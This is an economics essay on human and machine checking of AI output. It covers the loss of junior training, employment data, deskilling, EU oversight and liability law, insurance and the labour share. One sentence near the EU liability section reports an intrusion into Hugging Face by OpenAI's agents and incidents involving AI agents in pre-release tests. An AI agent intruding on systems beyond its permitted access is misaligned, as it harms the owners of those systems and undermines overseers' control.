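Developers can also train models to check work, for example by planting faults in good work and rewarding the model for finding them. This is most promising for faults that people already know how to describe. For research proposals and business plans, the training examples have to come from experts' judgements or from outcomes that take years to appear. Tests of this skill face a similar limit. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains 1,099 machine learning proposals scored by human reviewers. It treats the reviewers' opinions as the right answers, so a model that judged better than the reviewers would appear to be making errors.

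Tools improve machine checking, but so far not enough. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested how well ten models judge 300 papers from six disciplines. Access to structured tools raised four models' scores from roughly 20–33 to 47–52, only one grade higher, from E to D. Another strong model improved less.

Machine checkers also do not have to be perfect to replace people. The clinician in the radiology data apparently caught few of the AI's errors, and safety researchers at first agreed only slightly more often than chance. A firm choosing between a machine that misses 40 per cent of faults and a tired employee who misses 50 per cent and costs a hundred times as much would normally choose the machine. The argument from shared blind spots justifies a human checker only if people make different mistakes from machines. Language models learn from human writing,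 so they may have acquired some human blind spots.

### When human checking would stay scarce

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. This could greatly reduce human work. If 6 per cent of outputs are faulty, people can estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points by checking a random sample of 500, whether the machines produce ten thousand outputs or ten billion. The amount of human checking would then depend mainly on how many kinds of work there are and how often the machines change, and very little on the volume of output. The queue of outputs that Catalini and colleagues describe would matter much less.

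Sampling works badly for rare disasters. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one output in 100,000 would cause a disaster, people would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find none that would. Sampling is also of little use for a decision a company makes only once, or for work whose quality takes ten years to become clear, because nobody can supply the trusted answers in time.

Human checking is therefore most likely to stay scarce where failures are rare but very harmful, where results come late, or where tasks change faster than people can build reliable tests. Even there, human checkers are useful only if they catch errors that machines miss. There is fairly strong evidence that different machines' errors overlap, but none of these studies measures how far human errors overlap with machine errors, and much of the future value of human checkers depends on that.

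Checkers would not be well paid just because their work is hard. If neither people nor machines can tell a good ten-year plan from a bad one, a firm has no reason to pay much for the opinion of either. It would pay well only for people who have shown that they judge better, and in fields where results take years to appear, showing this may take most of a career.

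## How people become able to check expert work

A radiologist can catch an AI's mistakes only after reading thousands of scans. Much of this practice comes from routine junior work, which employers may now give to machines. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Missing Junior Loop" for the problem of firms automating the work that would have trained their future checkers.

### Experience as a stock

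In their model, people build up experience through routine work and through deliberate practice, such as exercises in a simulator. They lose it again through disuse:

change in experience = routine work + practice − d × experience

Here d is the share of experience that disappears each year. Experience settles where gains equal losses:

steady experience = (routine work + practice) / d

Work and practice are shares of people's total time. The table uses a d of 0.1.

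| | Routine work | Practice | Time left for steering and checking | Steady experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 |
| After automation, same practice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| After automation, more practice | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6 |

Less experienced people take longer to check the same output, so the share of output that people can verify shrinks too. In the last row, people spend as much time learning as they did before automation. But somebody has to pay for practice, whereas routine work earns money while people learn.

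Experience declines slowly. In the second row, it is still 4.4 after five years and 3.5 after ten, so a firm that stops hiring juniors may notice little for years. Rebuilding experience takes just as long as losing it. If experience disappeared only through retirement, at 2.5 per cent a year, half of the eventual loss would take 28 years to occur.

The equation assumes that people learn nothing from steering and checking. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of routine work, automation would reduce experience from 8 to 6 instead of from 6 to 2. The equation probably overstates the loss for people who already work as checkers. It fits beginners better, because few employers will pay them to check work they have never done.

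Classroom teaching is a poor replacement for practical experience. In a fuller version of the equation, Catalini and colleagues multiply theory by practical experience, so each adds little without the other. If theory has an exponent of 0.3 and practical time falls to a third of its earlier level, people would need 13 times as much theory to learn at the same rate.

### Why firms train too few people

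Suppose a junior accountant costs a firm $70,000 a year and does work worth $60,000. Three years of training then cost the firm $30,000. If the trained accountant is worth $20,000 a year more than the salary, the firm recovers its money in 18 months. But if a machine can do the junior's work for $10,000 a year, that work is worth only $10,000 to the firm. The same training then costs $180,000, and the accountant has to stay for nine years afterwards for the firm to recover it.

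Few people stay that long, especially when a rival that trained nobody can offer them most of the extra $20,000. Each firm does better by hiring people other firms have trained, but if all firms do this, nobody gets trained. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) mention this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* as one possible reason why firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

Juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. In the example, they would have to work for $20,000 a year to bring the firm's cost back to its old level, and few people could live on that without savings or family help.

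### Whether entry-level work is disappearing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 25 million US workers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, then compared the groups within the same firms so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to language models had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, but employment of older workers in the same occupations had not.

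The August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data to June 2026 and a simpler measure. Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown. The earlier estimate of 16 per cent used a different method and isn't directly comparable.

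The details mostly fit the Missing Junior Loop. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Employment of young people fell where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but not where they mainly use it as an aid. Total employment kept growing. The 16 per cent is a fall in the number of people employed, although Jane Wu (2026), one of Catalini's co-authors, presents it as a fall in hiring in her slides *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*.

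The fall is also much smaller than the 80 per cent drop in routine work in the worked example. If routine work fell by 11 per cent, steady experience would decline from 6 to about 5.5.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it applied to a smaller workforce. If an industry that employed 100 juniors and hired 20 a year now employs 88, the same rate brings in fewer than 18.

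Job advertisements suggest that demand has moved towards experienced people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that US entry-level postings fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7 per cent. People with at least ten years' experience made up 30 per cent of applicants for entry-level jobs, and a job that goes to one of them does not train a newcomer. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that leading technology companies in South Korea have stopped their open recruitment of junior engineers, and that only 4.4 per cent of IT postings there were for entry-level positions.

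The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes research in which employment was about 4 per cent higher in local industries whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Neither result rules out a fall in junior jobs, because growth in senior jobs could offset it in the totals.

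*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is good news for graduates' incomes, but it is weaker evidence about the supply of experts, because a graduate who cannot find work as an auditor and becomes a restaurant manager is employed but will not learn to check accounts.

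### How much of the decline AI explains

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, argue that newcomers suffer most when hiring slows. Their explanation is plausible but probably accounts for only part of the decline. The Census Bureau paper attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. In the payroll data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates began to fall.

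Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job postings from four English-speaking countries. When analyzed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they were analyzed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to nothing measurable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and found that AI still predicted a decline, so the result seems to depend on the data.

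The gap in young people's employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI is about 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves it. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate cause, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

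Part of the fall reversed an earlier boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also finds that the decline began before the chatbot's release.

ADP's clients are not typical of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, although the two sources nearly agreed for professional, information and financial services. So it is fairly clear that fewer young Americans are entering exposed office occupations, but much less clear how much of the decline AI has caused. Beginners lose practice whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether the jobs will come back. Lower interest rates could restore some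 of them, whereas better AI would probably remove more.

### Experts' work as training data

When an experienced lawyer corrects a contract drafted by AI, the law firm gets a better contract and a record of the correction. It can use that record to train the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, the knowledge available to machines grows through research and also by

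β × time spent steering and checking

where β measures how much of the experts' know-how the records capture.

More knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate. If a task costs 20 when knowledge is 5, and corrections add 1 unit of knowledge a year, the cost falls to 12.5 after three years and 10 after five, without any more compute. An expert who earns 12 for the task loses it during the fourth year, when automating it becomes cheaper. In practice the cost is likely to fall more slowly, because the hundredth correction of the same clause adds less knowledge than the first, and a change in the law can make old corrections useless.

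An individual expert has little reason to withhold their knowledge, even if they might want to. Suppose ten experts know the same method, and a developer offers each of them $20,000 to record it. Each recording lowers the future earnings of all ten by $5,000. Accepting therefore leaves an expert $15,000 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all ten accept, each receives $20,000 and loses $50,000. They would do better to refuse together or to bargain for more than $50,000 each. Catalini and colleagues doubt that experts can organise this kind of joint action in a global market. Experts close to retirement have fewer years of earnings to lose, so they may be willing to sell. Many others will never receive an offer, because their employers already record their corrections.

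*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI assistants help novices the most, partly because they spread the methods of stronger workers. There is little sign so far that this has reduced demand for experts in general. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent between late 2022 and mid-2026, and basic pay hardly changed with exposure. These figures cover all experienced workers, but those who produce training data may fare differently.

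A shortage of experts and the replacement of experts by machines are unlikely to be equally serious for the same task. If experts' corrections train machines to do and check the work reliably, a lack of new experts matters less. Otherwise, the remaining experts will be scarce and well paid. The danger is that young people avoid a profession because they expect machines to take it over, but the machines still need experts to check their work.

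### How AI affects learning and skill

Juniors who keep their jobs may still learn less if AI does the difficult parts of their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. People can therefore learn less from an hour of work with AI than from an hour without it, and the experience equation does not account for this.

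Experienced people can lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may account for some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months, much faster than a d of 0.1 a year would suggest.

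Whether AI help harms learning depends heavily on the tool's design. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores, but did not raise them. Better performance with a tutor is therefore not evidence of faster learning.

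### What simulated practice can replace

MIT Sloan says that practising with AI could compress years of work experience into months, but offers no data. The idea is plausible where important cases are rare. A radiologist who sees a disease once a year could study twenty examples of it in an afternoon.

How much practice people need depends on how much they learn from each hour of it. In the earlier example, routine work has fallen to 0.1, which leaves 0.9 of people's time. They would need the following amounts of practice to bring experience back to 6.

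| What an hour of practice teaches, compared with an hour of work | Practice needed |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 1.0 (more time than people have) |
| The same | 0.5 |
| Four times as much | 0.125 |

Catalini and colleagues expect people to learn far more efficiently from simulations than on the job. But in their equation, an hour of practice is worth at most as much as an hour of work, so the equation cannot represent that gain.

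They also propose a rule for deciding how much people should practise:

practice = d × (target experience − current experience)

Under this rule, experience settles below its target because people practise less as they get closer to it. With a target of 6 and routine work at 0.1, experience settles at 3.5. Constant practice of 0.5 would bring it to 6.

A more basic limit is that a very good simulator can also train a machine. If it reproduces a task perfectly, allows unlimited attempts and scores each one correctly, developers have what they need to automate the task. Catalini and colleagues recognise the related problem that faster feedback helps both people and AI agents learn, so they prefer tools that make an agent's work easier to inspect.

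Simulators are likely to help human checkers most when they are good enough to teach a person but too small or too crude to train a machine. A few hundred well-chosen cases might be enough to teach a doctor who already understands anatomy. For decisions whose results take ten years to appear, nobody has a reliable simulator for either people or machines.

### Paying for apprenticeships

Wu proposes supervised apprenticeships in verification, which would give beginners real cases. A junior could analyse each case before seeing the machine's answer, then compare the two and discuss the differences with an expert. The programming and school experiments suggest that this order would teach more than starting from the machine's answer. However, the junior would duplicate some of the machine's work, and experts would have less time for checking.

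In the accountancy example, a subsidy of $50,000 a year for each junior would bring the firm's training cost back to its old level. For 100,000 juniors, that would be $5 billion a year. A levy on every firm that employs accountants, including those that train nobody, could pay for it. However, firms might collect the subsidy for juniors they would have hired anyway, or machines might learn to do the checking before the juniors finished training.

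The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests organising hybrid work around training and mentoring. This would be a much cheaper improvement, and it could help beginners even if remote work explains only part of the fall in early-career hiring.

Apprenticeships could also show employers who is good at checking. If apprentices recorded their judgement of each case before anyone knew the outcome, employers could see within a few years whose judgement was reliable, at least where results come quickly. Catalini and colleagues likewise want people to have verifiable records of their past decisions. Such records would also be excellent training data for machines, so apprentices would have good reason to care who owned them.

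## Who answers for machine output

A licensed engineer who signs the plans for a bridge sells several services at once. The engineer looks for faults, pays for some of the damage if the bridge fails, and can lose their licence. Catalini and colleagues expect the same people to keep providing all of these services. They think firms will resemble an "AI sandwich", in which people set the aims, machines do the work, and experts check the output and take on the liability for it. But a firm could buy these services separately, and only some of them need a human.

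### What a signature pays for

Suppose an engineer charges $3,000 to approve a design that software has produced. Checking it takes ten hours at $150 an hour. After the check, the design still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A failure would cost $1 million in damages and end the engineer's career, losing another $500,000 in future earnings.

| Service | Price | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
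| Checking the design | $1,500 | Any person or machine that finds the faults |
| Bearing the loss | $1,000 | Anyone with enough capital, usually an insurer |
| Being open to sanction | $500 | A person or company that a court or regulator can punish |

People need to check machine output only where they catch faults that machines miss. Anyone with enough capital can cover the loss from a fault, although an insurer that knows nothing about bridges, for example, may charge the wrong premium to insure one.

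Sanctions imposed by a law or a profession are useful when damages are not enough of a threat. An engineer with $200,000 in savings cannot pay $1 million in damages, but will still be careful if a mistake could end their career. A regulator cannot threaten a machine in the same way, but can threaten the company that sells it. So sanctions depend on having a human only where the law requires one.

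### Why firms check too little

Suppose a $20,000 check would halve an expected harm of $100,000. A firm that bears all the harm saves $50,000 by checking, so it checks. A firm that bears 30 per cent of the harm saves only $15,000, so it does not. In general,

most a firm will pay for a check = share of the harm it bears × harm the check prevents

In this example, the firm checks only if it bears more than 40 per cent of the harm. This is why liability raises the verification budget in Catalini and colleagues' model. They also find that firms check less when their agents are better aligned, which can be sensible. If better AI reduced the expected harm to $30,000, the same check would prevent only $15,000 and would no longer be worth $20,000 to anyone.

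Firms often pay for less than the full harm they cause because victims cannot prove their case, or because each victim loses too little to sue. A firm may also be too poor to pay. Suppose the $100,000 represents a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 million disaster. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $5,000 and the check saves it $2,500. Making the firm liable for the whole disaster would not change its decision.

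Compulsory insurance could give firms a reason to check machine output if the insurer reduced the premium by $50,000 for those that do. Without evidence that a check took place, the insurer would have to charge careful and careless firms the same, and neither would have much reason to check.

Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and precedents that help other firms. In their equation, making every firm bear the full harm is enough to bring checking up to the right level. That seems too optimistic for shared tools. If a testing tool costs $1 million and would save each of 100 firms $50,000, they would save $5 million together, but no single firm would build it for its own use. The equation leaves this out because it treats one firm's effort as if it improved checking across the whole economy. Shared tools need public funding, which the paper also recommends,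 or a developer that can sell them.

### What the EU's oversight rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, but this requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

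Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output, stop them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answers. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

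Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, one overseer might be responsible for thousands of decisions, so the Act may create much less demand for human checking than its language suggests.

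### When software counts as a product

The EU's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), take effect sooner. They cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and they count software as a product. People harmed by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. A company that sells another developer's AI under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and it cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

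Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

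Firms have more reason to check machine output when victims can prove their claims more easily. If victims in the earlier example could win compensation for only 30 per cent of the harm, the firm would skip the $20,000 check. If the new rules raised that to 50 per cent, the check would save the firm $25,000 in compensation, so the firm would pay for it.

However, the directive covers only harm to people, their property and their private data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and financial loss without one of these harms, so it will usually not cover losses from a faulty contract, tax return or business plan. Liability for this kind of work, which makes up much of what AI now does, depends on contracts and national law, and suppliers can often limit what they owe. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase in October that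 customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

Each member state must also write the directive into its own law. Until it does, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that three of the 27 countries had finished and twelve had drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December.

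National laws will also differ. Under the directive, manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Reed Smith expects Finland to keep excluding this defence. That could matter greatly for AI, because some faults appear only after release.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to incidents involving AI agents, including some during tests before commercial release. Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive for the intrusion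 by OpenAI's agents in July, because only natural persons can claim for their own losses.

### What courts have decided

Courts have also applied older rules to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$812. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers had filed a document citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT and stood by it after the court questioned them.

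The airline had to pay even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. The lawyers could be punished because courts hold lawyers personally responsible for what they file. The judge objected to their failure to check the AI's output and admit the mistake, not to their use of AI.

AI-related lawsuits rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most of the suits concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so the increase is weak evidence that firms pay more often for errors in AI output.

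### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance policies have often covered AI by default because they did not mention it. The law firm Fenwick describes a shift towards explicit terms, which exclude AI more often than they cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording most insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses.

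In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else used AI to produce a piece of work. An accountant could therefore lose cover for the kind of lapse that a checker is supposed to prevent.

It is unclear how many insurers use such exclusions. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that one of the people who wrote the standard forms did not know, although *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have begun to apply them. Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies may still pay for some losses, such as a cyber policy when a logistics system fails.

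Insurance exclusions for AI may lead some firms to check more. Suppose an insurer pays 90 per cent of any loss from AI and charges the same premium whether or not the firm checks. The firm bears only 10 per cent of the loss, so it has no reason to buy the $20,000 check in the earlier example. If the insurer excludes losses from AI, the firm bears the whole loss and buys the check. But a firm with few assets may still not check, and its victims may receive nothing.

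AI is also difficult to insure because many firms use the same few models. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000, would expect claims of $10 million a year. If the losses were independent, claims would rarely exceed $13 million. But if one faulty model caused all the losses, claims would be zero in most years and $1 billion about once a century. If investors wanted 8 per cent a year for putting their capital at risk, each customer's annual premium would be a little over $1,000 in the first case and more than $8,000 in the second, although the average loss is the same.

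Some AI agents are now insured, including a voice agent cited by Catalini and colleagues that the software company ElevenLabs launched in February 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company first certified the agent, using simulated attacks to estimate its risk. Catalini and colleagues expect insurers to need continuous records of what agents do, including near misses, because past claims will quickly become a poor guide to risk as agents change. A certificate can also become a poor guide if the developer updates the agent after the test.

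### Whether firms will sell insured outcomes

Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will compete by guaranteeing results. Catalini calls this "liability as a service." He told Murray that the companies that can understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit."

A guarantee can help customers tell good work from bad. Suppose two bookkeeping services look identical, but one makes a serious error in 0.2 per cent of accounts and the other in 5 per cent. If both promise to pay $500 for each error, the promise costs the careful service $1 per account and the careless one $25. The careful service can therefore offer the guarantee at a price its rival cannot match.

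Guaranteeing results works for bookkeeping because errors usually appear quickly and cost a limited amount. A guarantee on a ten-year business plan would be much harder to sell. If the plan failed, the seller would blame the customer for carrying it out badly, and a customer with a guarantee would have less reason to carry it out well. Guarantees will therefore probably spread first in work that is already fairly cheap to check, and do little for the long-term work where Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to be scarcest.

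So far, the insurance market offers only limited support for the forecast, since a few new products have appeared alongside broad exclusions. But the exclusions could be a step towards separate AI policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, argues that without exclusions insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

### What a record of origin can prove

Anyone pricing a guarantee needs to know how the output was produced. Catalini and colleagues recommend cryptographic records, which can show what model and data a firm used, what tools the agent called and who approved the result. A digital signature makes it very hard to alter such a record without detection.

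In the paper's model, records of how an AI produced its work make more of that work affordable to check. Suppose a firm will pay up to $800 to check a report. Examining the content costs $700, and finding out how the AI produced it costs $300. If a reliable record cuts the $300 to $50, the total falls from $1,000 to $750 and the firm can afford the check. The paper overstates this benefit because it compares the budget with only the cost of checking the process. If examining the content cost $900, the check would exceed the budget even if the record were free.

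A signature can prove that a particular account approved a report, but not that anybody read it or that the report is correct. Records are more useful for settling responsibility after a failure, such as when a court asks whether the model, its data or a later change caused the harm. They would also help insurers reward firms for checking, provided the records show what the checker did as well as who approved the result.

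EU law already requires one simple kind of record. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Since 2 December 2026, this has also applied to systems that were on the market before August. The mark shows that a machine made the content, but not whether anyone checked it.

Catalini and colleagues go further and say that cryptocurrencies and similar systems are the easiest way to share such records between companies. Catalini founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab, co-founded the payments company Lightspark and helped to create Diem, the digital currency project formerly called Libra. His background is a reason to examine this argument separately from the general case for records, though it does not make the argument wrong. Companies that trust a common auditor or regulator can use ordinary signed logs, so a shared ledger without a central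 keeper is mainly useful when no such party exists.

### Blame without control

A firm can name someone as responsible for a machine without giving them much control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". They can absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the company behind it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

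In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis. But investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, and people find it hard to stay alert for hours while watching a machine that rarely needs help.

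Office workers can be answerable for more machine decisions than they have time to check. A reviewer who has to approve 400 machine decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can do only 48 a day but remains answerable for all 400.

Naming a responsible person can reduce checking. Suppose a firm bears 60 per cent of the $100,000 harm in the earlier example. Checking saves it $30,000, so it pays $20,000 for the check. If the firm can pass half of its share to a named employee, the check saves it only $15,000, so it stops checking. The employee would benefit from the check but may have neither the money nor the authority to order it.

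Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all. The AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring that overseers have authority and support. But Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not deal adequately with the design and working conditions that make people rely too much on machines.

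The product liability directive protects victims better against this kind of blame-shifting. A manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not shrink because someone else, such as a tired reviewer who missed the defect, also made a mistake. But the directive does not protect the reviewer from discipline or dismissal.

### When accountability supports wages

If software could check the bridge design as well as the engineer for $50, the fee would fall from $3,000 to $1,550. An insurer could take the $1,000 for bearing the loss, and any profit would go to the owners of the insurer's capital. The engineer would keep $500, which only offsets the risk to the licence. Professionals can also earn a return as owners if they bear risk with their own money, as partners in an accounting firm may do.

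Experts can still earn a wage from knowledge that prevents losses. If an expert's check prevents $50,000 of harm that no machine would catch, a firm that would bear the whole loss will pay up to $50,000 for the check, or less if many people could do it. Catalini and colleagues expect the best checkers to end up at a few large firms with enough capital to guarantee the work. Those experts could be very well paid, mainly for reducing the firms' losses.

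A legal requirement can support wages even when the human adds nothing, but the number of jobs depends on how much human time it requires. If a country approves 20,000 designs a year and the law requires ten hours of human review for each, the country needs about 110 full-time engineers. If the law requires only a ten-minute signature, two engineers could sign them all. The AI Act's general oversight duty sets no minimum time per decision, so firms may be able to meet it with very few people.

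## Labour income, capital income and ownership

When software or an insurer takes over part of a professional's job, the fee for that part goes to whoever owns the software or the insurer's capital. If this happened across the economy, the labour share in national income data would fall. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of US employees made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

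### Different measures of the labour share

Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and government earn from production in a country, and in principle it equals GDP. The 49.6 per cent figure comes from Commerce Department data and counts only employees' pay, so it leaves out a self-employed plumber's income, even though most of that income is payment for work.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a labour-share series that includes the self-employed, assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, and excludes government, non-profit organisations and households (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). By this measure, labour's share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (BLS, *Labor share at its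 lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, calls this a share of GDP, but the series leaves out about a quarter of GDP.

Suppose an economy earns 100. Employees receive 50, the self-employed earn 5 for their own work, 15 goes to replacing worn-out equipment, and owners and the government receive the other 30. The labour share is 50 per cent if it counts only employees and 55 per cent if it includes the self-employed. Leaving the 15 for equipment out of total income, because nobody can spend it on anything else, raises the second figure to about 65 per cent. This adjustment will matter more as AI chips become a larger part of the capital stock, because they need replacing much sooner than buildings.

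### Why the data do not yet show an AI effect

Most of the decline in the US labour share happened before ChatGPT existed. Barr, a Federal Reserve official quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Crosby puts it at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. Phillips shows it mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

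Prices explain much of the latest fall. The BLS measure can be written as

labour share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 per cent, output per hour at 1.4 per cent and the price of output at 7.0 per cent. The labour share fell from about 53.7 per cent to 52.9, before a small revision. With the same growth in pay and productivity, but prices rising at the 2025 rate of 2.4 per cent, the labour share would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Machines that replace workers would normally raise output per hour and lower prices. A chip shortage may have contributed to the price rise, but so may many things unrelated to AI.

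Market power also reduces labour's share, even without automation. If a firm pays its workers $60 for every $100 of sales and then raises its prices by 10 per cent without losing customers, labour's share falls from 60 to 54.5 per cent.

A change in employment status can also change one measure and barely affect the other. If an employee becomes a contractor and does the same work for the same money, employees' share of gross domestic income falls. The BLS measure hardly changes, because it still counts the contractor's hours as labour.

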